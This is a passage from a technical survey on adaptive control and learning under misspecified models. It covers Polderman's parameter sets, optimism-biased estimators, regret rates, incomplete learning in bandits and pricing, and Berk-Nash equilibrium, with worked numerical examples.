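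*Adaptive Control of Markov Chains*, a thesis on the same finite-candidate problem, also gives a game-theoretic interpretation of the set of possible equilibria. The connection with games was therefore already present in work on adaptive control.

Linear systems behave similarly even if a and b can take a continuous range of values. Campi and Kumar use a theorem that, for almost every true system, the least-squares estimate converges, though its limit may vary from run to run. The remaining error lies only in directions about which the controller has collected a finite amount of information. With one state, one input and a constant gain k, such an error changes a and b but not a + bk.

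### Polderman's two sets

The Dutch mathematician Jan Willem Polderman described the possible outcomes geometrically. In *A note on the structure of two subsets of the parameter space* (Polderman, 1986), he defines two sets of models for a true system (a₀, b₀). Writing k(a, b) for the gain that is best under a model, they are

- G, the models for which a + bk(a, b) = a₀ + b₀k(a, b), and
- H, the models for which k(a, b) = k(a₀, b₀).

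G contains the self-confirming models, and H contains those that yield the truly best gain. Polderman calls G the possible limit points of an adaptive controller and H the desirable ones.

With one state and one input, each set consists of curves in the plane of possible (a, b) values. The two-model example used only one wrong point on G. Here are some others for the same backwards heater:

| Model's a | Model's b | Gain k | Closed-loop coefficient, predicted and real | Average cost, predicted and real |
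|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.073 (true) | −0.50 (true) | 0.029 | 0.058 | 1.004 |
| 0.57 | 1.17 | −0.300 | 0.223 | 1.147 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.618 | 0.382 | 1.618 |
| 1.16 | 0.59 | −1.000 | 0.573 | 2.977 |

As the gain approaches −1.854, the closed-loop coefficient approaches 1 and the cost grows without limit. A controller can therefore perform arbitrarily badly even when its model matches all the data it generates.

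H also contains wrong models, such as a = −0.073 and b = 0.5, which reverses both signs. These changes cancel in the formula for k, so the controller would apply exactly the right gain of 0.029. But this model predicts a closed-loop coefficient of −0.058, and the real one is +0.058. Evidence against the model accumulates slowly, at about 0.01 bits per step, and the estimate moves away from it.

*On the Necessity of Identifying the True Parameter in Adaptive LQ Control* (Polderman, 1986) shows that the problem is no easier for a designer who wants only the best gain for the heater and doesn't care about the true parameters. Many models yield that gain, but generically G and H meet only at the true system. A controller that has settled on the best gain, under a model that matches its data, must therefore have found the true system.

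The proof is short. Suppose that a model (a, b) belongs to both sets.

1. Because it is in H, it recommends the true best gain k. Because it is in G, its closed-loop coefficient under k is the real one. Call this coefficient L.
2. Two systems with the same gain and the same closed-loop coefficient have the same running cost. Since k is best for both, their optimal costs J are also equal.
3. The condition for the best gain is rk = −bJL. It holds for the true system with b₀ in place of b, so bJL = b₀JL.
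4. If L isn't zero, b = b₀. The closed-loop coefficients are equal, so a = a₀ as well.

The same steps work with matrices as long as the true A is nonsingular, meaning that no nonzero state goes to zero in one step without input or noise. In the one-dimensional case, if a₀ is zero, the best input is zero whatever b₀ is. Polderman's continuous-time result doesn't need this condition.

Polderman assumes nothing about how the controller computes its estimates, so the result applies to least squares and any other method. Because the result is so general, he can't show that a given method converges to G, except in the one-dimensional case, where an earlier analysis had covered a specific algorithm. He also doesn't claim that controllers usually reach the true parameters. These are a single point on a curve, and learning can stop at any other point on it.

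### When a wrong estimate does no harm

Step 4 of the proof fails if inputs carry no penalty (r = 0). The best policy then removes the whole predictable part of each deviation, so k = −a/b and L = 0. Engineers call this *minimum-variance control* because only the noise remains.

Suppose the true values are a = 0.8 and b = 0.5, so the best gain is −1.6. A model with a = 1.6 and b = 1 recommends the same gain and correctly predicts a closed-loop coefficient of zero. So does any other model that multiplies both true values by the same nonzero number. Even a model with a = −0.8 and b = −0.5, which has the wrong sign for the input's effect, recommends the best gain. Under minimum-variance control, every model in G is also in H, because if a model correctly predicts that its own gain brings the coefficient to zero, that gain must be the right one.

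*Adaptive control with the stochastic approximation algorithm* (Becker, Kumar and Wei, 1985) proves that a well-known adaptive controller can settle on the wrong parameters. If no simpler controller achieves the same minimum variance, the controller's estimates converge to a random multiple of the true parameters. That multiple differs from 1 with positive probability, and in some cases with certainty. *A Robust Adaptive Minimum Variance Controller* (Praly, Lin and Kumar, 1989) explains that the controller still becomes optimal because its control law uses only ratios of the estimates, which stay the same when all the estimates are multiplied by the same number.

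*Self-Tuning and Convergence of Parameter Estimates in Minimum Variance Tracking and Linear Model Following* (Kumar and Praly, 1986) shows how a designer can recover the true parameters when the output must follow a moving target instead of staying at zero. If the target's movement is varied enough, the estimates again converge to a random multiple of the true values. One of the coefficients is 1 by definition, but the controller estimates it along with the rest, so dividing the other estimates by this one gives the true parameters.

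Whether an error is harmless depends on what the designer wants the controller to do. Suppose a designer reuses the model with a = 1.6 and b = 1, which worked perfectly when inputs carried no penalty, for a task where inputs are penalized as heavily as deviations. The best gain computed from the model is −1.19, but the best gain for the true system is −0.50. The average penalty is 2.52 with the model's gain and 1.79 with the best one. A designer who trusted the model's past record would have expected no trouble, though data collected under the new gain would soon contradict the model.

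### Why the surviving errors are pessimistic

In the table of models for the backwards heater, no wrong model has a lower cost than the truth. This isn't a coincidence. For any model in G,

J(estimate) = cost the model predicts for its own gain
= cost that gain really incurs
≥ J(truth).

The first line holds because the gain is the best one under the model, the second because the model matches the data, and the third because no gain can do better on the true system than the best gain for that system.

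So a model that keeps matching the data may understate what is achievable but can't overstate it, just as the driver could keep underrating route B but not overrating it.

Kumar and Becker (1982), in *A new family of optimal adaptive controllers for Markov chains*, used this regularity to correct the problem. If estimation errors all lean in one direction, a designer can bias the estimator in the opposite direction. Their controller still computes the best policy for its current estimate, but when choosing that estimate, it gives extra weight to models under which good performance is possible.

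Mete and colleagues write the rule as a choice of the parameter θ that maximizes

log-likelihood of θ + α(t) g(J\*(θ)),

where J\*(θ) is here the highest average *reward* achievable if θ is true, g is any positive increasing function, and α(t) is a weight that depends on time. The weight must grow without limit, because a wrong model may have gained a lead from early noise, and under that model's own policy the data will never reduce it. But α(t)/t must go to zero. Evidence against a model that fails to predict its own closed loop accumulates in proportion to time, and the bonus must not outweigh that evidence. Under these conditions, the average reward equals what a controller with full knowledge would earn.

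This proof needed a finite list of candidate models in a finite Markov chain, and Kumar later extended it to linear systems with a finite list. Campi and Kumar dealt with a continuous range. Their estimator minimizes

Σ (x_s − ax_{s−1} − bu_{s−1})² + μ_t J(a, b),

where the sum runs over all past steps s up to t. J is a cost again, so the extra term favors models with a *low* J. The weight μ_t must grow without limit, but more slowly than log t.

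In the two-model example, the optimal costs are 1.618 and 1.004, a difference of 0.614. Suppose early noise gave the wrong model a lead of 1 in the sum of squared errors. With ordinary least squares, the lead lasts forever. With μ_t equal to the square root of log t, the extra term outweighs the lead after about 15 steps. The controller then switches to the true model's gain, and the new data confirm that the switch was correct.

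The same weight would need about 41,000 steps to overcome a lead of 2, and about 24 billion to overcome a lead of 3. A larger constant in front of μ_t would shorten these times, but the example shows that a guarantee about the infinite long run may mean little over any practical period. If the weight grew like the square root of t, as the result for finite Markov chains allows, it would overcome a lead of 3 in 24 steps. Campi and Kumar's proof doesn't cover weights that grow this fast, but they say that their limit may be very conservative and that they need it mainly to prove stability.

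A continuous range of models is harder to handle because noise can make a wrong model fit the data better than the true one. Any single wrong model can gain only a finite advantage this way, so the largest advantage on a finite list is also finite. Among infinitely many models, the advantage of the best-fitting one can keep growing. Campi and Kumar avoid this problem by comparing each model with a composite, which takes its values from least squares in the directions where information keeps growing and from the true system in the others. The composite converges to the true system, and its disadvantage in fit stays bounded.

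They then prove four things, all with probability 1:

- In the limit, the estimated model's optimal cost is no higher than the true optimal cost.
- The number of steps up to time t at which the model mispredicts its own closed loop by more than any fixed amount grows no faster than μ_t.
- The same bound applies to the number of steps at which the gain differs noticeably from the best one.
- The system remains stable, and its long-run average cost is exactly J(truth).

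Because the closed loop matches at nearly all steps, J(estimate) can't stay below J(truth), and the extra term keeps it from staying above. The two costs must therefore agree. Only one gain achieves the lowest cost on the true system, so the controller must be using that gain.

The result assumes Gaussian noise, a controller that observes the full state, and a known bounded set that contains the true parameters in its interior. It covers all true systems in that set except for a subset with zero volume. To update its estimate, the estimator has to solve its minimization again using all past data, whereas ordinary least squares can update its previous estimate with little computation.

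Mete and colleagues see this work as an early justification for *optimism in the face of uncertainty*, the now common practice of acting on the most favorable model that the data still allow. They report that later versions also perform well over finite periods, in theory and in simulations against other leading methods. But for Markov decision processes, nobody yet had an efficient way to compute the biased estimate that was guaranteed to find the true maximum.

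### What it costs to find the parameters

Another way out is to experiment by adding small random inputs to those the controller recommends. These break the fixed relationship between u and x, so the controller can gradually estimate a and b separately from its records, but they also disturb the room. *Regret* is the cumulative cost over T steps above what a controller with full knowledge would have incurred. A controller stuck on the wrong model of the heater has a regret of about 0.614T, or 614,000 over a million steps.

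Added noise can reduce this to the order of √T. Mania, Tu and Recht showed in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2019) that the extra cost per step is proportional to the square of the error in the estimated parameters. If the variance of the added noise falls like 1/√t, the direct cost of the noise over T steps is proportional to √T. By step t, the controller has gathered information proportional to √t about the direction that its normal inputs don't reveal, so the squared error falls like 1/√t, and the resulting cost also adds up to about √T. More noise would increase the direct cost, while less would increase the cost from parameter error. Max Simchowitz and Dylan Foster proved in 2020 that, apart from logarithmic factors, no method can improve on this rate in the worst case if the system is fully unknown.

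According to *Adapt and Stabilize, Then Learn and Optimize* (2025), earlier methods of this kind required either an initial policy that already stabilized the system or very small initial errors. Its method avoids this requirement by first adjusting the control law directly, without using an estimated model. *Rate-Optimal Regret for the Safe Learning-based Control of the Constrained Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2026) achieves the √T rate while also meeting a probabilistic safety constraint at every step, but leaves open whether certainty equivalence could do the same.

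Some systems allow much lower regret, and two papers from the autumn of 2026 explain which. Liu (2026), in *Controller Identifiability*, calls a change in the parameters *invisible* if it leaves the closed loop unchanged under the best gain. An invisible change matters only if it also changes the best gain. A system has *controller identifiability* if no invisible change does this, even to first order.

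Liu considers an unknown system whose distance from a known one shrinks like T to the power −1/4, where T is the number of steps. The best achievable worst-case regret is of order log T if the known system has controller identifiability and √T if it doesn't. In an easy case, where the best gain hardly varies among nearby systems, regret stays bounded. Over a million steps, √T is 1,000 and log T is about 14, though the constant factors also matter.

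For the heater with r = 1, controller identifiability fails if a and b are both unknown. Raising b and adjusting a to keep a + bk fixed doesn't change the data, but it changes the best gain. This is Polderman's result applied to small changes. If the designer knows b, observing a + bk reveals a, and the conflict between learning and control disappears. Knowing a instead also works, as long as the best gain isn't zero.

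Liu's analysis requires the cost function to penalize every input. Vignola, Zeilinger and Lee (2026), in *Polylogarithmic Regret via Certainty Equivalence in Degenerate LQR*, allow unpenalized inputs, so their analysis covers the harmless parameter errors of minimum-variance control. With one state, one unpenalized input and nonzero a and b, the only small parameter changes that the data can't reveal multiply a and b by the same factor. These changes leave the optimal gain the same, so controller identifiability holds. They prove that when it holds, certainty equivalence has an expected regret of at most order (log T)², after a warm-up with added noise that lasts for a number of steps proportional to log T. The controller never has to find the true parameters, but it needs an initial stabilizing gain and rough bounds on the system.

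They illustrate the result with a simulated cart that has to balance a pole, with no penalty for pushing the cart. A push changes the cart's speed and the pole's rotation in a ratio that depends only on the pole's length, which is easy to measure. One learner was given this ratio and estimated only the overall strength of a push, while another estimated the two effects separately. In 100 runs of 700,000 steps, the first learner's regret was consistent with the slow growth the theorem predicts, while the second's grew visibly faster.

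Free inputs aren't always enough. Vignola and colleagues construct a system with two state variables,

x₁′ = x₂/4 + θu + noise and x₂′ = u + noise,

in which only θ is unknown. If θ is zero, the best input is always zero, which reveals nothing about θ. If θ is slightly positive or slightly negative, the best inputs are small and have opposite signs in the two cases.

Suppose θ has size Δ. Near-optimal inputs also have size about Δ, and they shift the next state by only about Δ² in one direction or the other. The evidence per step is proportional to the square of this shift, or Δ⁴. Choosing the wrong sign adds a loss of about Δ² per step. If Δ shrinks like T to the power −1/4, the total evidence over T steps stays bounded, so the controller can't reliably tell the two signs apart, but the total loss from choosing the wrong one grows like √T. Larger inputs would reveal the sign sooner, but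 they would add a loss of the same order. Vignola and colleagues prove that no policy can avoid this √T growth, whether or not inputs are penalized.

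## Learners that stop receiving information

The controllers in the last section got stuck because two models predicted the same data under one control law, so more data could not distinguish them. A learner can also keep a false belief when its actions carry information about the error. If the actions become less informative fast enough, the total information stays finite however long the learner runs, and noise in the data can leave it with the wrong answer. *Incomplete learning* means that an estimate has a positive probability of converging to a wrong value in this way.

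### Giving up on the better machine

Each round, a gambler chooses between two slot machines. She knows that the steady one always pays 50 cents. The risky one pays $1 with probability 0.6 and otherwise nothing, an average of 60 cents a play, but she doesn't know its odds. She plays *greedily*, trying the risky machine first and staying with it as long as its average payout so far is at least 50 cents.

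She leaves as soon as her losses outnumber her wins. Let h be the probability that this ever happens. With probability 0.4 she loses the first play and leaves at once. With probability 0.6 she wins it. To leave after that, she must first lose her one-win lead, which happens with probability h, and then fall behind, which again happens with probability h. So

h = 0.4 + 0.6h².

The solutions are 2/3 and 1, and the smaller one is correct because she wins on this machine more often than she loses. She therefore abandons the better machine two times in three, after an average of five plays. If she had committed to 100 plays, the average payout would have been below 50 cents less than 2% of the time.

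Once she leaves the risky machine, her estimate of it never changes, so only a pessimistic error can last, as with the driver's beliefs about route B. The statistician Herbert Robbins identified this problem in 1952 and proposed *forced exploration*, in which the learner runs scheduled experiments regardless of its current estimates.

### Optimal plans can give up too

The greedy gambler ignores the value of what she might learn, but taking that value into account doesn't remove the problem. In *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, Rothschild (1974) considered a seller who updates her beliefs correctly and follows the plan with the highest expected discounted profit, taking full account of what she would learn from each price. With positive probability, she still settles permanently on the worse price.

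The slot machines show why. Suppose the gambler now knows that the risky machine pays out with probability either 0.6 (good) or 0.4 (bad), and initially thinks both equally likely. Each win multiplies the odds that the machine is good by 1.5, and each loss divides them by 1.5, so her belief depends only on wins minus losses. Her best plan is to play until losses exceed wins by some number m, then switch to the steady machine. She never returns, because playing the steady machine gives her no information about the risky one. By the same argument as before, the probability that losses on a good machine ever exceed wins by m is (2/3)^m.

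The best m depends on her discount factor δ:

| δ | Best m | Probability of abandoning a good machine |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 (greedy) | 1 | 67% |
| 0.9 | 2 | 44% |
| 0.99 | 6 | 8.8% |
| 0.999 | 11 | 1.2% |

With δ at 0.99, she leaves when the chance that the machine is good has fallen to about 8%. Each further play would probably cost her 10 cents, and the small chance of higher payoffs later no longer justifies that. More patience makes the error rarer, but its probability stays above zero for any δ below 1. Her plan is still optimal, because no other plan had a higher expected discounted payoff given what she knew at the start.

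This gambler gives up the risky machine altogether. *Price dispersion and incomplete learning in the long run* (McLennan, 1984) showed that learning can also stop when a seller can choose any price and so can always make small adjustments. Suppose a seller without costs thinks that average daily sales at price p are either 8 − p or 14 − 3p. At a price of 3, both formulas give sales of 5. If she gives the first formula a probability of 2/3, then 3 is also the price that maximizes her expected revenue today. She charges it and learns nothing from her sales about which formula is right. The best price is 4 if the first formula is true and about 2.33 if the second is. If the probability she gives the first formula is close to 2/3, she charges a price close to 3 and learns very little. A seller who gives some weight to future revenue can stop learning in the same way if that weight is small enough.

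In 1988, David Easley and Nicholas Kiefer extended these findings to fairly general sets of actions. In *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (2016), Esponda and Pouzo connect this work to self-confirming equilibrium. In both cases, people may optimally end up with incorrect beliefs because experimenting lowers their immediate payoff.

### An estimate that stalls

In the pricing example, information fades gradually as the price approaches 3. Keskin and Zeevi (2017), in *On Incomplete Learning and Certainty-Equivalence Control*, analyze this kind of fading in a simple model in which the response to a control x is

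y = θx + noise.

In one example, a doctor knows the effect of a standard dose. Here x is the difference between the dose given and the standard one, and θ is the patients' unknown responsiveness.

In their main example, the true θ is 2.5 and the noise has a standard deviation of 3. The learner starts with x = 1. After each response, it computes the least-squares estimate of θ from all its data and sets x to the estimate minus 1. If it knew θ, it would choose x = 1.5.

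The estimate approached 2.5 on about 80% of 2,000 simulated paths. On the other 20% it approached 1, where x is zero and the response is pure noise. Those paths stayed close to 1 when Keskin and Zeevi extended the simulation from 10,000 periods to 30,000.

To see how this happens, write J for the sum of the squares of all controls so far, including the current one. J measures how much information the learner has collected. Let e be the difference between the current response and the learner's prediction. The least-squares formula then gives

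next x = current x × (1 + e/J).

When x is close to zero, e is almost entirely noise, so each period multiplies x by a random factor that averages about 1. Repeated multiplication by such factors tends to shrink a number. For instance, a rise of 30% followed by a fall of 30% leaves 91% of the original. If J is 10, a typical period reduces x by about 5%. A smaller x adds almost nothing to J, so x keeps shrinking at nearly the same rate. The error in the estimate also pulls on x through e, but this pull is proportional to x, so it weakens as x shrinks.

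### Why there are only two outcomes

Keskin and Zeevi prove that the estimate must converge either to θ or to the *uninformative estimate*, the value at which the learner chooses x = 0. Substituting the responses into the least-squares formula gives

estimate = θ + (sum of each control times its noise) / J.

If J grows without limit, a law of large numbers makes the last term go to zero, and the estimate converges to θ. If J stays finite, the squared controls have a finite sum, so the controls go to zero and the estimate goes to 1.

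Keskin and Zeevi prove by contradiction that the second outcome has positive probability. If J were certain to grow without limit, the estimate would always approach 2.5, so it would eventually stay away from 1. But the first period's noise can put the estimate into a narrow interval just below 1. They show by induction that the estimate then stays in that interval forever if the running average of the later noise stays within a certain band around zero. The average of independent noise goes to zero in the long run, so there is a positive probability that it never leaves the band, which contradicts the assumption that J is certain to grow without limit.

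The stalled estimates also settle faster than the correct ones. In the simulation, their average squared distance from 1 fell by about 1% per period, while the average squared error on the successful paths fell only in proportion to 1/t. A stable estimate is therefore not evidence that learning has succeeded. The standard error, 3/√J in this example, is a better indicator because it never goes to zero on a stalled path.

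Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins had already shown in 1982 that a learner of this type can get stuck at the edge of its permitted range of controls, which disproved an earlier conjecture based on simulations. Keskin and Zeevi's example has no such edges, since x can take any value. The outcome depends on whether the learner can reach an uninformative estimate. A learner that knew in advance that θ was at least 1.5 would always choose an x of at least 0.5. J would then grow by at least 0.25 every period, and the estimate would converge to the truth with probability 1.

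The result also holds for a family of nonlinear responses. In one such simulation, with a noise standard deviation of 6, 30% of paths stalled. With two unknown parameters, learning can stop in many places. In a pricing example where the best price was 1.1, Keskin and Zeevi found that prices settled at various other values. In that model the uninformative price is the average of all past prices, so it moves during learning and nobody can predict where a stall would happen.

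### Changing parameters and shorter memories

Changes in θ do not always restart learning. In another simulation, θ rose and fell between 2.5 and 4.5 in cycles of 4,000 periods, and 20% of the estimates still converged to 1. Keskin and Zeevi prove that learning can still stall under bounded changes if θ eventually stays on one side of the uninformative estimate and at some distance from it. The response depends on θ only through θx, so when x is almost zero, even a large change in θ barely affects the data. Varying x over the same kind of cycle would have prevented the stall.

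When θ followed a random walk, about 45% of the paths stalled. The walk is unbounded but keeps returning toward 1, where even a learner that knew θ would choose an uninformative control.

Steady drift away from 1 helps much more. Keskin and Zeevi simulated θ growing as 1 + √(8 log(t + 1)), from about 3.4 in the first period to 9.6 in period 10,000, and more than 96% of the estimates followed it. The response to any given x grows with θ, while the noise stays the same size. Keskin and Zeevi prove that sufficiently fast drift can make the probability of a stall arbitrarily small, though not zero. They present the simulation as an example of this theorem, but its drift is much slower than the theorem requires. With this noise, a 95% guarantee against a stall would need a constant of about 410 instead of 8.

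A designer usually can't choose how the world drifts, so Keskin and Zeevi also propose changing the estimator. Their modified learner keeps x fixed for a window of periods, then estimates θ from that window alone and chooses the next x as before. The smaller x is, the longer the window lasts. In the simulations, x² times the window's length had to be at least 250 log t, where t is the period in which the window ends. Each new estimate therefore uses more information than the last, and an old error can't carry over into it.

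If θ is constant and differs from the uninformative estimate, this learner stalls with probability zero and its estimates become arbitrarily accurate, both without forced exploration. But recovery can be slow. Just after the first window, the rule would hold a control of 1.5 for about 760 periods and a control of 0.1 for more than 300,000.

In the simulation with θ fixed at 2.5, more than 95% of the paths ended with an error below 5%. Much of this improvement must come from the first window, which kept x at 1 for 200 periods. That alone reduces the standard error to about 0.21, so an estimate of 1 would be seven standard errors from the truth. The original learner had only one observation before it began to adjust x, so the comparison doesn't show how much the shorter memory contributes.

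### Thompson sampling with two wrong models

Random choice can also keep information coming in. In *Thompson sampling*, the learner draws one of its candidate models at random, using the probabilities it currently assigns to them. It takes the best action under that model and updates the probabilities from the result. Every candidate with nonzero probability therefore has a chance of being acted on. The method works well when one of the candidates is true. Dai, Chen and Qian (2026), in *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, study how it behaves when none of them is.

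They mostly use rewards with Gaussian noise, but wins and losses make the calculation simpler. Suppose a gambler has two models of two new machines, Left and Right:

| | Left pays out | Right pays out |
|---|---:|---:|
| Model 1 | 75% | 25% |
| Model 2 | 25% | 75% |
| Truth | 70% | 60% |

The best choice is Left under Model 1 and Right under Model 2. Left is in fact the better machine. A win on Left or a loss on Right triples the odds in favor of Model 1, and a win on Right or a loss on Left triples the odds in favor of Model 2. Both machines win more often than they lose, so each model gains support on average when the gambler plays the machine that is best under that model.

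Dai and colleagues prove that in this situation the gambler ends up certain of one model, and that chance decides which. The probability u that she ends with Model 1 depends on her current odds. It must equal the expected value of u after the next result, and it must approach 1 as she becomes certain of Model 1 and 0 as she becomes certain of Model 2. For these machines, u is about 70% if she starts with even odds, 84% if she starts with odds of 3 to 1 in favor of Model 1, and 53% if she starts with odds of 3 to 1 against it. So a gambler who starts with even odds has about a 30% chance of ending up permanently on Right, where she wins 10 percentage points less often.

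The random draws don't prevent this. Once the odds strongly favor Model 1, each play of Left typically multiplies them by about 1.55. The probability of drawing Model 2 then falls so fast that the gambler plays Right only a finite number of times.

If either model had been true, results from both machines would have favored it on average, and she would have found it. Neither outcome meets the strict requirement that her model match the data exactly. Left pays out 70% of the time and Model 1 predicts 75%, but Model 1 still fits the results from Left better than Model 2 does. Dai and colleagues show that both outcomes are Berk-Nash equilibria, which require only the best available fit.

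When the gambler gives Model 1 a probability of one third, the expected evidence from her next play favors neither model. Above that threshold her belief in Model 1 tends to rise, and below it her belief tends to fall. If she starts from even odds, her probability of ending with Model 1 is 70%. This probability is easy to confuse with the threshold. An appendix to the paper gives the formula for the threshold as the probability that the first model wins, but the proof of the main theorem shows that the two are different.

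With other errors in the models, the learner may never settle on one action. Dai and colleagues consider a firm that is wrong about how strongly sales respond to price and has two candidate values for the overall level of demand. A high price looks best under one value and a low price under the other. If the firm overestimates price sensitivity, sales at each price can support the value that led the firm to choose it, so the firm may settle permanently on either price. If it underestimates price sensitivity, sales at each price can support the other value. The firm then keeps switching between the two prices forever, even though demand itself never changes.

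## Berk-Nash equilibrium: when no available model is true

The gambler's two models of her slot machines formed a *misspecified model class*, a set of models that does not contain the true one. Misspecification is common because most models that people use simplify something. Esponda and Pouzo developed Berk-Nash equilibrium for learners in this situation, who may have no model that matches their data exactly.

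### Best fit instead of exact fit

As before, let T be the way the world truly works and p the agent's policy. Let C be the class of models the agent considers. The misfit of a model M in C is

K(p, M) = Σ f(s, a) × D( T(· | s, a) ‖ M(· | s, a) ),

where the sum runs over all states s and actions a, and f(s, a) is how often p produces that state and action. D is the KL divergence between what really follows and what M predicts. A policy p and a belief over the models in C form a *Berk-Nash equilibrium* if two conditions hold:

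- Optimality: no other policy has a higher expected payoff under the belief.
- Best fit: every model to which the belief gives positive probability has the smallest K(p, M) in C.

The equilibrium is named after John Nash and the statistician Robert Berk, who worked out in 1966 which candidates Bayesian beliefs concentrate on when none is true. While an agent follows p, evidence for one candidate over another accumulates at a rate equal to the difference in their misfits. In the long run, only the candidates with the smallest misfit still have any probability.

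If C contains a model that is right about every action, the smallest misfit is zero. The best-fitting models then match the data exactly, so the equilibrium is self-confirming. If all the best-fitting models also agree about every action, including untried ones, it is a Nash equilibrium.

### A seller who underestimates price sensitivity

In one of Esponda and Pouzo's examples, a seller can charge either 2 or 10. Daily sales really average 34 at the low price and 2 at the high one, with a standard deviation of 1 at each price. Average daily revenue is therefore 68 at the low price and 20 at the high one. The seller assumes that average sales are a − b × price, with a between 33 and 40 and b between 3 and 3.5. The line through both true averages has a = 42 and b = 4, which she has ruled out.

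Neither always charging 2 nor always charging 10 is an equilibrium. If she always charges 2, she sells 34 a day, and the only line in her class that fits this has a = 40 and b = 3. That line predicts sales of 10 at the high price, which would bring in 100, so she raises her price. If she always charges 10, she sells 2 a day, and every line in her class that fits this predicts revenue of at least 53 at the low price, so she lowers her price.

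If she uses both prices, the best-fitting line depends on how often she uses each:

| Share of days at the low price | Best a | Best b | Predicted sales at 2 (true: 34) | Predicted sales at 10 (true: 2) | Price the model recommends |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 25% | 38 | 3.50 | 31.0 | 3.0 | Low |
| 50% | 39 | 3.50 | 32.0 | 4.0 | Low |
| 75% | 40 | 3.50 | 33.0 | 5.0 | Low |
| 97.2% | 40 | 3.33 | 33.3 | 6.7 | Either |
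| 100% | 40 | 3.00 | 34.0 | 10.0 | High |

In every row but the last, the seller keeps trying both prices and eventually has plenty of data on each. Her estimates still differ from row to row because no line in her class can be right at both prices, and the best fit has the larger error at the price where she has less data. Regular trips on the other road would have corrected the beliefs of the driver choosing between two roads, but experimenting only changes which wrong model the seller believes.

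The only equilibrium is to charge the low price on 35 days out of 36. The low price is optimal under the model when the share of low-price days is below that level, so the share rises until the high price becomes optimal and the share falls again. The price therefore switches endlessly, as Dai and colleagues found for a firm that underestimates price sensitivity.

### Errors that the same data can reveal

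In a self-confirming equilibrium, no test on the agent's own data can expose the error, but the seller's data easily exposes hers. Her equilibrium model predicts sales of 6.7 at the high price, and she sells about 2. The gap is more than four times the standard deviation of the noise, so a single day at that price is strong evidence against the model. She keeps it because Bayesian updating only compares the models in her class with each other, and the others fit even worse overall.

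She would still have to choose the right test. Checking sales at each price would immediately reveal that her model is wrong, but checking total revenue would not. The model predicts average revenue of 66.7, which is exactly what she earns. She earns slightly more than predicted on low-price days and much less on the rare high-price days, and the best-fitting b makes these errors cancel.

In another of Esponda and Pouzo's examples, an instructor praises or criticizes students after a first performance and then watches a second. The two performances are independent, so a bad one is usually followed by a better one whatever she says. She overlooks this and assumes that the second performance equals the first plus a fixed effect of her feedback. She also dislikes giving undeserved feedback, in proportion to how far the first performance was from average.

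If that cost is 2 per standard deviation, she ends up criticizing the 81% of students who score less than 0.88 standard deviations above average, including many who did well. She believes that criticism raises the next performance by 0.33 and that praise lowers it by 1.43. If she had praised everyone above average and criticized everyone below, she would have estimated effects of 0.80 in each direction. The true effects are zero under any policy. She could discover her error from her own notes, because her model predicts the same improvement for every student she criticizes, but the weakest improve most and the good ones usually get worse.

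However, a model that detectably misfits the data may do no harm. Suppose that income equals effort plus luck, that the tax on income z is z²/240, and that effort x has a personal cost of x²/240. The best effort is 60. A taxpayer who thinks she pays a fixed share of her income mistakes her average tax rate for the rate on her next dollar, which is higher. She settles on an effort of 80, which lowers her average payoff by 3.3. Another taxpayer fits a straight line with an intercept. Her model is also wrong, because the tax schedule is curved, but she chooses 60 if luck is normally distributed, because the slope of the best-fitting line then equals the average rate on an extra dollar at her level of effort.

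### Which equilibria learning can reach

Esponda and Pouzo prove that if behavior has a positive probability of settling on a policy, that policy is a Berk-Nash equilibrium. Their agents maximize the current period's payoff, and small random changes to payoffs make behavior vary smoothly with beliefs. For agents who plan ahead, the proof also requires that all best-fitting models predict the same consequences for the actions the agent takes. Otherwise, the agent might still have a reason to experiment.

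The theorem doesn't guarantee that behavior will settle, and beliefs can keep moving even if the agent's actions have no effect on the data. Suppose an observer watches tosses of a fair coin but considers only two models, one in which heads has probability 1/4 and one in which it has probability 3/4. Both fit the coin equally badly. Each head triples the odds in favor of 3/4, and each tail divides them by 3, so the logarithm of the odds follows a random walk. The observer will become 99.9% sure of one model, later 99.9% sure of the other, and so on forever. If the best action differs between the two models, her behavior will keep changing too.

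Drew Fudenberg, Giacomo Lanzani and Philipp Strack used this kind of instability in 2021 to narrow down the possible outcomes. Berk-Nash equilibrium requires an action to be optimal under some belief over the best-fitting models. They showed that an action can be a long-run outcome only if it is optimal under each of those models, counting models that predict the same results for that action as one. If the action is strictly best under all of them, some starting beliefs make it permanent with probability arbitrarily close to 1.

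Esponda and Pouzo prove a converse that covers more equilibria but assumes less careful agents. When the best-fitting models make the same predictions about the actions taken, each equilibrium has some starting belief from which learning reaches it with probability 1, provided that agents may make mistakes that shrink to nothing over time. In the proof, agents start almost convinced that the equilibrium policy is right and keep to it unless they see strong evidence against it. The result therefore shows that an equilibrium can last, but not that a typical learner would find it.

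The theorems also require that if a model in the class gives zero probability to a possible outcome, the class also contains models close to it that don't. Suppose that action A succeeds a quarter of the time and B three quarters. The agent considers two models. The first gives A no chance of success and B the correct 3/4, while the second gives both a chance of 1/4. Payoffs are such that A is optimal under the first model and B is optimal under the second. If the agent ever takes A and succeeds, she must reject the first model for good. She then takes B forever, although the first model gives the correct probability for B and the second doesn't. Her behavior settles even though this problem has no equilibrium.

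A 2025 theorem by Esponda and Pouzo, which Xu and colleagues restate, gives a weaker prediction for learners that never settle. It uses a procedure that starts with all actions and repeatedly removes those that are not optimal under any belief the agent could learn from a mix of the remaining ones, until no more can be removed. If the agent's beliefs concentrate on the models that best fit her past mix of actions, every action she keeps returning to survives. In the seller's case, both prices survive.

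### Computing equilibria when actions change the state

In 2021, Esponda and Pouzo extended their definition to Markov decision processes, in which actions also affect the next state. In this version, the misfit weights each state-action pair by its long-run frequency under the policy. A policy can change which model fits best by leading the agent to different states.

*A Mathematical Programming Approach to Computing and Learning Berk–Nash Equilibria* (Zhu and Han, 2026) studies how to find these equilibria when the agent plans over an infinite horizon. It proves that one exists if there are finitely many states and actions, the misfit is a well-behaved convex function of the model's parameters, and every policy keeps visiting every state. The last assumption allows untried actions but not unvisited states, so it excludes some of the most natural cases of self-confirming error.

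For a finite list of models, they write the equilibrium conditions as a system of equations and inequalities that a computer can check. They also propose a learning method that picks a model at random each round, favoring those with a low misfit so far. It then runs the policy that is best under that model and measures the misfit on the resulting data. A small reward for randomness keeps the policy from changing abruptly when the model changes slightly.

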